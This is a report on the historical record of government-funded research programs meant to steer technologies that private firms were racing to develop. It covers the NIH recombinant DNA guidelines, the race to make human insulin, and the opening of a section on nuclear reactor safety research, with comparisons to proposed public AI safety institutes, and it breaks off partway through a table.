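# Public research programs meant to control technologies that private firms were racing to develop: their historical record

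## What counts as controlling a technology through public research

Governments have several times paid for research on a technology that private firms were competing to develop and sell. The US government did so with nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, with gene splicing and cryptography (the mathematics of keeping messages secret) from the 1970s, with computer chips in the late 1980s and with the human genome in the 1990s. European governments paid for CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where the World Wide Web began. In some cases the officials and scientists involved wanted to make a technology safer or keep it from people who might misuse it, and in others they had different aims. All of these cases offer evidence on whether publicly funded research can change the direction of a technology that firms are racing to develop.

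A public research program is research that a government pays for and directs, in its own laboratories or through grants, contracts or a consortium (an organisation through which competing firms carry out shared research). It differs from regulation, which sets binding rules backed by penalties, though the two often occur together. A regulator can order a firm to stop, while a laboratory director can publish a finding and hope that somebody acts on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes a similar distinction between knowledge of a risk and the legal, political and managerial capacity to act on it, and holds that managing a risk takes both. Research supplies the knowledge, and in most of the historical cases the outcome depended on whether anybody combined it with the capacity to act.

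### Four aims

"Control" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it tend to run them together:

- Reducing accidents: finding out how a reactor or a laboratory organism could hurt people, and how to prevent it.
- Restricting access: keeping a technique away from hostile governments or criminals, and sometimes from the general public.
- Keeping results open: making sure that no single firm owns something that everyone else needs.
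- Keeping an industry in national hands, so that a country does not have to depend on foreign suppliers.

These aims can conflict. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, found that American limits on exporting strong encryption probably slowed its spread abroad. He also found some evidence that the limits reduced US software companies' market share, and they weakened computer security at home. The limits were therefore a partial success for an intelligence agency, but not for a software company or a bank. Any judgment of a program's success has to start from the aim.

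Three well-known programs were not control programs in the ordinary sense, but this report includes them because people who want new public research institutes often cite them as models. CERN's founders wanted to do particle physics. The backers of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, wanted to strengthen those firms against Japanese competitors, which counts as control only in the sense of keeping a technology in national hands. The Human Genome Project set out to read human DNA, and open access became contested once a private company, Celera, entered the race.

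### Four tests

A program *shaped* a technology if it led firms to change something, such as a design, a launch date, a safeguard, a price or a standard. A standard is a published technical specification that products follow so that they work together or meet a required level of safety. A program *followed* if its staff studied, approved or wrote down what firms had already decided. The same program can do both. If officials copy the best firm's safety practice into a standard, they follow that firm but may still shape what its less careful rivals do.

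Four tests help to tell the difference.

1. Timing: did results arrive before firms committed themselves?
2. Lever: did the program hold anything that lets it affect firms, such as grant conditions, licences, purchasing, a standard, free data, or results that firms need?
3. Decision: did a firm change a specific decision?
4. Counterfactual: what would probably have happened without the program?

The timing test comes from an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in 1980. He argued that people who try to control a technology early know too little about its harms to justify the effort. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms have built factories by then, customers have changed their habits, and both will resist giving these up.

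This can't be literally true, because it would make control hopeless, and the history of pollution shows that it isn't. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine need not bring a new kind of danger. Engineers understood the effects of exhaust fumes long before they could have predicted the next car engine. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before the controls caught up. That worked because dealing with most of the damage could wait. Late research therefore counts less against a program when firms can repair their products afterwards than when the harm is irreversible.

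The government's levers depend largely on who takes its money. Early biotechnology companies received no federal grants, so the federal guidelines on gene splicing did not bind them (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The decision test guards against counting conferences, publications and polite statements from industry as influence. The counterfactual test is the hardest, since no one can observe what would have happened without the program. The answer usually depends on what rival laboratories, insurers, courts and the firms themselves were already doing.

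### An invented example

Suppose that in 2030 three firms are racing to sell a household battery that occasionally catches fire. Two of them, Ash and Birch, are domestic, and the third, Cedar, is foreign. In January 2031 the government opens a fire laboratory with $40 million to spend over three years. In June 2033 its engineers publish the design of an internal barrier that adds $30 to the cost of a battery and prevents nine fires in ten.

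Ash ordered $600 million of factory equipment for the old design in 2032, so the result comes a year late for Ash. Birch has not ordered anything yet. The laboratory has no authority over either firm, but the housing ministry, which buys a fifth of all household batteries, announces that from March 2034 it will buy only batteries with the barrier. The rule leads Birch to switch to the barrier that month. Ash gives up the ministry's business and keeps selling the old design to private customers.

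Birch sells 500,000 batteries a year. One old-style battery in 5,000 burns at some point in its life, so each year's sales would lead to 100 fires, or 10 with the barrier. Over ten years of sales, the laboratory's director could claim 900 fires prevented. But Birch's own engineers were already testing a similar barrier, and insurers had told the company that they would stop covering the old design in March 2035. Without the laboratory, Birch would probably have switched a year later than it did. On that assumption, the program prevented 90 fires, and the other 810 would have been prevented anyway. The research cost $40 million and the barriers another $15 million, or roughly $610,000 per fire prevented, which may still be money well spent.

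The same example shows three ideas that economists use when they argue about public research money. The first is a spillover, a benefit from one organisation's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. Cedar gets a spillover if its engineers read the published design and fit the barrier to their own batteries. Spillovers are the usual argument for public funding, because a firm that expects rivals to copy its safety research has less reason to do any.

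The usual objection to public research is that it crowds out private research that would have happened anyway. Suppose the firm Ash had set aside $10 million for its own fire research and cancels it when the government's $40 million laboratory opens. The public has spent $40 million, but total research spending has risen by only $30 million.

Matching funds are one attempt to deal with this. The ministry might offer $20 million on condition that the firms together put in another $20 million, so that a firm cannot leave taxpayers to pay for everything. But a company can relabel research it had already planned as its contribution. Companies that pay half the cost will also expect a say in the topics, and they will tend to pick questions they already wanted answered, which pushes a program toward following the firms.

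### Why these cases come up in debates about AI

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It is one area of AI safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) groups it with AI control, which constrains harmful behaviour, and interpretability, which examines a model's inner mechanisms.

Private companies build the leading AI systems, and governments have begun founding institutes to test and study them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People who want to go further cite historical precedents. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes an international AI research coalition in the spirit of CERN as an increasingly prominent proposal. CESAER's *Europe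 needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a call by the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens for a single centre with CERN's independence and stability. Their stated purpose is to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, so this is control in the sense of keeping a technology in national hands. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, would leave ultimate control of such an institute with its member countries.

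According to the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, opponents also appealed to history, calling the CERN label misleading because the politics that produced CERN no longer exist. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a sharper objection. It argues that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will rather than research, so a center "without teeth" would not change companies' incentives. In terms of the four tests, this means the lever matters more than the laboratory's findings. If so, a generous research budget would achieve very little on its own.

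Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) recommends that an institute be an independent organisation with an irrevocable endowment. It argues that bodies inside government are politically fragile, citing what happened to the US AI Safety Institute within two years of its founding, and that bodies funded by industry tend toward consensus.

### Two readings of the record

*Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (Chehadé, 2024) argues that scientists set good rules early, which business and government sensibly adopted, and that these rules brought nuclear weapons, gene splicing and the Internet under control. Chehadé, an investor, wants no more than two dozen independent scientists to write a similar framework for AI, which companies would adopt voluntarily, with governments stepping in only when necessary.

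His examples are fairly weak support. The Pugwash conference on nuclear weapons, which he puts first, met in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. It was a meeting rather than a research program, and the race was between states rather than firms. Vermeer has a better example in the early Internet, which he thinks might be a best case for partnership between government and the private sector. The US government paid for the initial research, was an important first customer, and then deliberately handed control of the standards to private organisations. But the public money came so early that there was hardly a commercial race to steer.

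The opposing view is that public bodies arrived late and ratified what private interests wanted. Its most detailed statement is Wright's *Developing American and British Regulatory Policy for Genetic Engineering, 1972-1982* (1994). Drawing on years of interviews and archival research, Wright traces how governments adopted controls on gene splicing in the 1970s and dismantled nearly all of them by the early 1980s. She argues that the interests of elite researchers and a growing industry explain this retreat better than the science does, because much of the uncertainty about the hazards remained. *Scientific slop*, a paper on AI and genomics, is similarly critical of Asilomar, the 1975 conference where biologists agreed on safety rules for gene splicing, saying it "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively". But the paper praises the Bermuda Principles, the genome researchers' agreement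 to release their data quickly, and says they lasted partly because research funders were committed to them.

*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos finds three competing stories about Asilomar: responsible self-government, a self-serving attempt to escape oversight, and a needless disruption of good science. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds the criticism that self-regulation won scientists autonomy for a while but bred public distrust in the longer run.

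Some of the disagreement arises because Chehadé and Wright ask different questions about the same events. Chehadé is impressed that rules came early, while Wright looks at who wanted them and how long they lasted. Both could be right about gene splicing, but neither point shows what companies would have done without the rules.

### Few cases, and famous ones

Vermeer says he chose his four technologies (nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering) primarily because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and also because they differ from one another. This is a sensible way to check a popular analogy but a poor way to estimate how often public programs work, because a program that changed nothing rarely becomes famous enough for anyone to propose copying it. Any list of famous cases, such as Asilomar and the Human Genome Project, has the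 same bias. The bias need not always make governments look better, since spectacular failures become famous too, but it certainly leaves out unremarkable failures.

Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. By that definition, rules against a danger that was never real cannot fail. Their lack of failures is not evidence that they did any good, so any record of accidents has to be considered alongside the counterfactual test.

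Other researchers have faced the same problems. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The limits acknowledged in these works include the lack of direct counterfactuals, the sample size of one in any single case, and possible bias in the surviving record. Hatz still finds such comparisons useful, partly because we learn something when a policy that worked for reactors would clearly fail for software. That seems right, and it suggests giving more weight to *how* a program affected firms than to a count of successes and failures.

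The cases also differ from AI in ways that could skew the comparison. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that many gene-splicing researchers in the 1970s worked in universities, while most AI developers work for private companies. Conditions on university grants therefore reach far fewer of the relevant people in AI. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have done better with risks that arise from research itself, with dangers with familiar causes, and with systems such as reactors and airliners, where a few competent operators can build precaution into the equipment. They have done worse with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. Laboratory gene splicing and reactor safety belong to the easier group, while AI, on the whole, looks closer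 to the harder one.

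## Recombinant DNA: the NIH guidelines and the race to make insulin

Recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, is a technique for moving genes from one species into the cells of another. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A biologist cuts these loops open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, then cuts DNA from another organism, such as a frog, with the same enzyme. In a test tube, some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist puts them back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy.

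Foreign DNA makes up less than one part in a thousand of an altered bacterium's DNA, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Talbot was an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. But a bacterium that can read the added gene will make the protein it encodes, and by the late 1970s several teams were racing to produce human insulin this way. At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle.

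### A cancelled experiment, a pause and a conference

Biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began building a plasmid to carry genes of the monkey virus SV40 into bacteria, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The virus causes tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube, according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*. The intended host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected, and Berg called off the experiment.

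The technique then became easy because Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found an enzyme that leaves "sticky" single-stranded ends on the DNA it cuts, so that pieces from any two organisms will join. Boyer described the new methods in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made their letter public (Grace, *The Asilomar Conference*, 2015).

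The Academy formed a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments voluntarily. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write rules and oversee experiments measuring the hazards, and they called for an international meeting. According to Grace, some scientists disagreed with the pause, but everyone observed it.

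About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Three eminent scientists in the field, James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the final document. The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), whose original members were all scientists, first met the day after the conference ended.

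NIH took sixteen months to turn the conference report into rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the RAC's chairman. He recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were losing their hold on scientists and some communities were threatening to ban the research. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They governed NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

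### Walls and weak bacteria

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside a laboratory, while biological containment leaves them unable to survive outside it.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | More precautions, above all safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | An inward air flow through the entire laboratory |
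| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports for all experiments, and further barriers around them |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, with laboratory tests showing that at most one cell in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals had confirmed |

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reasoned in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They recommended a "moderate risk" laboratory and a weakened host for work with it. Under the 1976 NIH guidelines, a biologist who wanted to splice random fragments of human DNA into *E. coli*, hoping to find the insulin gene, needed either a P4 laboratory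 with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host. The same experiment with rat DNA required a P3 laboratory with an EK2 host.

The scientists at Asilomar had been far less worried about purified DNA with a known, non-toxic function, a distinction that mattered a good deal in the insulin race. They thought it was safe to copy such DNA in existing hosts in a "low risk" laboratory, because it could not contain anything unknown.

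### The research behind the rules

Berg and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival. They gave research on these questions high priority, and noted that the molecular biologists doing the splicing did not usually do this sort of work. These biologists would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

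One line of research aimed to build a safer bacterium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, spent about a year weakening *E. coli* K-12 and named the new strain chi-1776 for the American bicentennial. The laboratory has to supply it with diaminopimelic acid to build its cell wall and either thymine or thymidine to make DNA. Ultraviolet light kills it, as do the bile salts found in the gut. NIH certified it as an EK2 host.

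Chi-1776 grew slowly and biologists found it awkward to work with, so using it slowed their research. Weakening the host was also of little use if its plasmid could move into a healthier bacterium before the host died. For this reason, the Asilomar scientists had asked for plasmids that could not transfer themselves as well as for weak bacteria. In April 1977 Curtiss himself wrote to Fredrickson that, after his own experiments and reading, he no longer believed that putting foreign DNA into K-12 strains endangered people.

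The second line of research tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH and their colleagues used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in rodents but is not known to infect people. They spliced its complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and looked for signs of infection. The experiment resembled the one Berg had cancelled, but it used a mouse virus instead of a monkey virus, with mice as a model for people. NIH required them to do the work in a P4 laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

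The team first had to know how infectious the viral DNA was on its own. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. Still, injecting a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram of the DNA in its natural coiled form was enough to infect them. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. Viral DNA released by a bacterium in the gut would therefore probably do very little there.

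In the main experiments, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, whether the mice ate them or were injected with them. When the team used a bacterial virus as the carrier and gave it two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, injections did infect mice, though much less efficiently than polyoma itself.

Critics emphasized this result because it showed that splicing could, in principle, open a new route of infection. Animal viruses do not normally travel inside bacteria or the viruses that infect bacteria. Defenders replied that the virus infected far less effectively by this route than by its usual one, and that a mouse was more likely to catch it from another mouse. The defenders were right about the risk the experiment was designed to test, but it involved only one virus and could not settle other worries, such as a gut bacterium that made a hormone or a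 toxin.

Opponents had also sued in federal court in May 1977 to stop the study, but the judge refused to block it in March 1978. The study was meant to measure the hazards, but it required scientists to make the sort of organism that worried the opponents.

### Looser rules, and in what order

The polyoma results came too late to explain the first major relaxation of the NIH guidelines. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, and the papers appeared that March. Rowe sat on the RAC, so its members may well have heard early results, but the committee had started redrafting in January 1977.

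The revision rested mainly on a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in infectious disease shared what they knew about *E. coli* K-12. Talbot reports that they agreed that K-12 is harmless and that recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen, but Fredrickson writes, more cautiously, that K-12 was unlikely to become an *epidemic* pathogen. A bacterium could make a laboratory worker ill without causing an epidemic, and Wright has criticised the use of the Falmouth consensus on this point.

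Fredrickson thought the original rules were flawed partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Within six months the guidelines clearly needed changing, but NIH had provided no procedure for doing so, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The revised version lowered containment requirements for many experiments, exempted others and set out a regular way to make further changes. It also brought in more outsiders by expanding the RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health, and requiring each local biosafety committee to include two people from the surrounding community.

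After that the rules loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that in January 1980 NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. It relaxed the rules for other hosts in November 1980 and exempted K-12 research altogether in July 1981. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the whole code voluntary. The RAC discussed their proposal in April 1981, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the code compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

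Most of the reassurance behind these changes came from experience and from what specialists in infection already knew. By 1978 scientists had published more than 250 studies using the technique, with no sign of harm, and signatories of the 1974 letter said that their view of the risk had changed strikingly. Talbot credits NIH's risk experiments with part of the scientific support, which is plausible for the polyoma results and the relaxations of 1980 and 1981. But NIH did not publish even a proposed plan for a general programme of risk research until April 1979, three months after the first relaxation and nearly five years after Berg's committee had asked for experiments on the hazards.

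### Who had to obey

The other federal agencies that funded gene-splicing research adopted the guidelines, but no federal law extended them to companies. A committee of federal agencies recommended such a law in 1977, and members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. The proposals ranged from licensing researchers and laboratories to halting the research completely until scientists had assessed the risk. One major bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

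Scientists had a lot to do with Congress's failure to pass a law on recombinant DNA research. In February 1977 NIH invited leading researchers to read passages from the draft laws, including their heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalled that scientists and their organisations then appealed strongly to Congress, and that legislators' enthusiasm cooled over the following year. There was also a dispute over whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. A narrower bill in 1980 would have required companies and others outside the guidelines only to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it either.

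Some local governments passed binding rules. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February. Talbot lists five other towns and two states, New York and Maryland, that made the guidelines mandatory.

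### Three routes to insulin

The teams racing to make insulin met these rules in quite different ways.

The UCSF team, led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, started with the rat insulin gene. Early in 1977 the team copied the gene in bacteria using the plasmid pBR322, which the RAC had approved but NIH had not yet certified, so the work broke the guidelines. The team destroyed the material, repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and published in June. *Science* magazine revealed the breach in September, and senators questioned the scientists about it at a hearing that November.

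The breach was minor as a safety matter. NIH certified pBR322 within months, and it became one of the most widely used plasmids in biology. The legal consequences were also slight. The episode came up in a patent suit between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that breaking NIH's rules was not material to whether an invention could be patented.

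Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard first lost time to the Cambridge moratorium. In 1978 its members got bacteria to make rat proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin. To work with the human gene, they needed a P4 laboratory, the strictest level of containment, which Harvard did not have. In September 1978 they flew to Porton Down, a British government site with a history of biological weapons research, and worked in P4 conditions there for about a month. When they analysed the results, they found that rat DNA had contaminated their material and that they had copied the rat gene again.

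The third team avoided most of this. Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in 1976, worked with the chemist Keiichi Itakura and the geneticist Arthur Riggs at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles. Insulin consists of two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. Instead of taking the gene from human cells, the team used laboratory chemicals to build a piece of DNA for each chain, one 77 base pairs long and the other 104. They put the two pieces into separate bacteria, purified the chains and joined them. Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in September 1978, the same month the Harvard group was at Porton Down.

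A gene assembled from chemicals cannot contain a hidden virus, so the argument for a P4 laboratory did not apply to synthetic DNA, and the NIH guidelines required much lighter containment for it. The guidelines did not bind Genentech because it was a private company, although Swanson promised to follow them.

The NIH rules probably did not steer Genentech toward a safer method, because Riggs and Itakura had already applied to NIH early in 1976, before the guidelines came out, for money to make a smaller hormone, somatostatin, from a synthetic gene. NIH turned them down, and Genentech paid for the work instead. They chose synthesis because Itakura was good at it and because it suited short proteins. The rules did slow down two university teams that had chosen a different method, but Genentech might have won anyway. The guidelines were not to blame for the contaminated DNA, though spending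 a month in an unfamiliar laboratory and working through glove ports probably made the work harder.

The clearest effect of the NIH guidelines on the race to make insulin was to put publicly funded labs at a disadvantage, because the guidelines were a condition of grants.

### Ten litres

Lilly signed a contract with Genentech in August 1978. Insulin could be made in a flask, but to sell it, Lilly would have to grow bacteria in tanks holding thousands of litres. At that scale, the guidelines did affect companies to some extent.

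The ten-litre limit goes back to Asilomar. Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to put off growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make potentially harmful products, because more organisms could escape from large volumes. The 1978 NIH guidelines required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above that volume. The rule did not bind private companies, but they submitted their plans voluntarily. The RAC reviewed several, including plans for human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH approved them. Talbot mentions no refusals. In April 1980 NIH published recommendations for physical containment in large-scale work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lilly's insulin for sale in October 1982.

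Companies had reasons to follow rules that they could have ignored. When NIH issued the revised guidelines in December 1978, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, wanted the FDA and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. The FDA announced the same day that it intended to propose regulations. Lilly could not sell insulin without the FDA's approval, so it had good reason to document its compliance. Congress might still pass a law, and a city council might impose its own restrictions, as Cambridge had done. NIH's review helped companies show that they were acting responsibly.

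NIH also adapted its rules to suit private firms. Companies feared that submitting plans would expose trade secrets, and Fredrickson acknowledged that NIH had limited power to protect them. In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance. It specified how the agency would protect confidential information, and it allowed firms to register experiments and have their safety committees checked. Fifty-one companies had registered such committees by 1983.

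The NIH review probably didn't change much about what Lilly built. Drug companies had decades of experience growing microbes in closed tanks to make antibiotics, and they had their own reasons to keep the contents in and stray organisms out. The review may have delayed larger batches, and it meant that outsiders looked at the plans before production began, which was more scrutiny than most new industrial processes got. But the evidence suggests that NIH followed the companies on tank design. There is a stronger case that NIH influenced companies through the registered safety committees, since a new biotechnology company might not otherwise have set one up.

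### Precaution, politics or scare

Talbot wrote in 1983 that ten years of work with millions of spliced organisms had revealed no actual hazard, and that the dangers "were initially overestimated". Some people call the guidelines a successful precaution, because research went ahead and nobody was hurt, while others call the whole affair a scare. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon changed his mind about it.

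The clean safety record cannot settle whether the precautions were justified, because if the K-12 strain was harmless, the record doesn't show that containment worked. The precautions have to be judged on what people knew in 1975, when experts disagreed about the risk. By that standard, a seven-month pause and a set of rules meant to be loosened look reasonable to sceptics and enthusiasts alike only if the loosening was prompt. The weak part was the two and a half years in which the rules were frozen. Fredrickson conceded that people might one day regard the affair as "a social aberration", but held that uncertainty about a risk is a good reason for caution.

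Better physical precautions were one benefit of Asilomar that did not depend on the risk being real. Grace notes that many scientists from other fields were then entering biology laboratories with no established safety habits, and that both Berg and the geneticist George Church later counted these precautions among Asilomar's most important results.

The failure of the bills gives good support to Wright's political reading, that elite researchers and a growing industry drove the retreat from controls. Scientists lobbied against legislation, and Fredrickson openly hoped that Congress would not try again. The scientists had an interest in looser rules, but as far as anyone can tell, they were also right about the biology of K-12. The lasting drawback of their victory was that companies remained outside a binding system, which would have mattered a great deal had the organisms been dangerous.

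Berg came to think that the method would work less well for later technologies. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from a biotechnology company, quotes him attributing Asilomar's success to its timing: scientists resolved the issue before an entrenched opposition had formed. He said newer issues are often tied to economic self-interest. Hardly any company had money at stake in gene splicing in 1975, but several did by the time Lilly wanted its large tanks. By then, NIH's role had shrunk to reviewing what those companies chose to send.

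### The committee's long decline

As the laboratory rules became less important, the RAC took on a second role in gene therapy, the treatment of patients by adding genes to their cells. NIH approved its first such experiment in 1990, after the committee reviewed it. But the FDA had legal authority over the same experiments, and in July 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing the RAC. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) reports that 41 of the 61 public comments that addressed abolition opposed it. But industry comments favoured abolition by eight to four, and all eleven that discussed the committee's power to approve experiments supported ending that power.

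As a compromise, the director proposed keeping the committee as a forum for public discussion, cutting it from 25 members to 15 and leaving approval to the FDA. The RAC lost its approval power in 1997. In 2019 NIH replaced it with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which advised on new biotechnologies in general. NExTRAC's members learned in May 2025 that NIH was closing it, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, dates the termination to June and gives the official reason as saving money. The members met for the last time in September 2025 and presented a report on involving the public in medical research.

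NIH may soon replace the guidelines themselves. It published a draft policy on 19 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October (NIH, 2026). The draft covers all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including toxins and disease organisms that have not been genetically altered. It would let a single member of a local committee approve some low-risk work, while NIH would still decide on first requests to lower containment for the most dangerous organisms. Institutions would have to post their accident reports online.

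NIH's leverage still comes from its funding, as it did fifty years ago. Its proposed policy would apply to all relevant research at any institution that takes NIH money, but not to companies that take none. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions outside the policy. A separate federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA is also limited to federally funded science, and only Congress can extend it to everyone else, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* points out.

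## Nuclear power: reactor safety research during the rush of orders

The US government had much more control over nuclear power than over gene splicing, because nobody could build or run a reactor without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC also paid for research on reactor accidents. But in the 1960s utilities ordered large reactors much faster than the AEC's laboratories could test the equipment that was supposed to stop those reactors from melting.

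### When a reactor loses its water

Most American power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core, which consists of uranium pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes called cladding. A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a pipe breaks and the very hot, high-pressure water turns to steam and rushes out, which engineers call the blowdown. The nuclear chain reaction stops by itself because steam is too thin to slow neutrons enough to sustain it.

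The core stays hot because the radioactive products of fission keep decaying. At the moment of shutdown, they give off about 7% as much heat as the reactor does at full power. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity produces roughly 3,000 MW of heat, so a core that lost its water would still be producing about 210 MW at that moment. At high temperatures still well below its melting point, zirconium-alloy cladding reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and makes the tubes brittle. If they shatter, the debris can block the flow of cooling water, and the fuel may melt.

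An emergency core cooling system has to get water back in before that happens, by either spraying or flooding the core. Until about 1966 the AEC treated the containment building as an independent last barrier that would hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. Larger cores undermined that confidence, because so much molten fuel might breach the building or burn down through its floor, a possibility nicknamed the China syndrome. From then on, public safety depended heavily on cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real accident.

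### One agency, two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to keep the public safe from it. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, the AEC's regulatory staff reviewed licence applications with advice from an outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A separate branch, the Division of Reactor Development, ran the safety research, though its main job was to develop new kinds of reactor. The regulators had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), so they could only request experiments and wait for them to be done.

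The AEC published its first large accident study, WASH-740, in 1957. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed a very large release of radioactive material from a reactor near a city and estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They ran no experiments on how to prevent these consequences, so the study was less useful for reactor design than for insurance. In the same year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $560 million in liability cover for a nuclear accident at a low price. The act probably weakened one incentive for firms to pay for safety research themselves. Brookhaven later revised the study for larger reactors, but the AEC did not publish the revision.

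### Fixed prices and bigger reactors

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515 MW plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The industry called this a turnkey contract because in theory the utility would only have to turn a key. General Electric expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to show that nuclear power could beat coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies sold twelve more plants this way in three years. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars on their turnkey contracts before giving them up in 1966. By then utilities were buying reactors on ordinary terms.

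The table shows the orders alongside the progress of the AEC's main experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho. The percentages are the nuclear share of all generating capacity that American utilities ordered each year. The order figures come from Walker, except for the blank in 1964, which comes from the American Nuclear Society's *New reports no old facts nuclear plant construction delay and cost*.

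| Year | Reactor orders | Research on loss of coolant |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Oyster Creek and others | Start of the LOFT program; AEC hopes for a finished reactor by 1965 |
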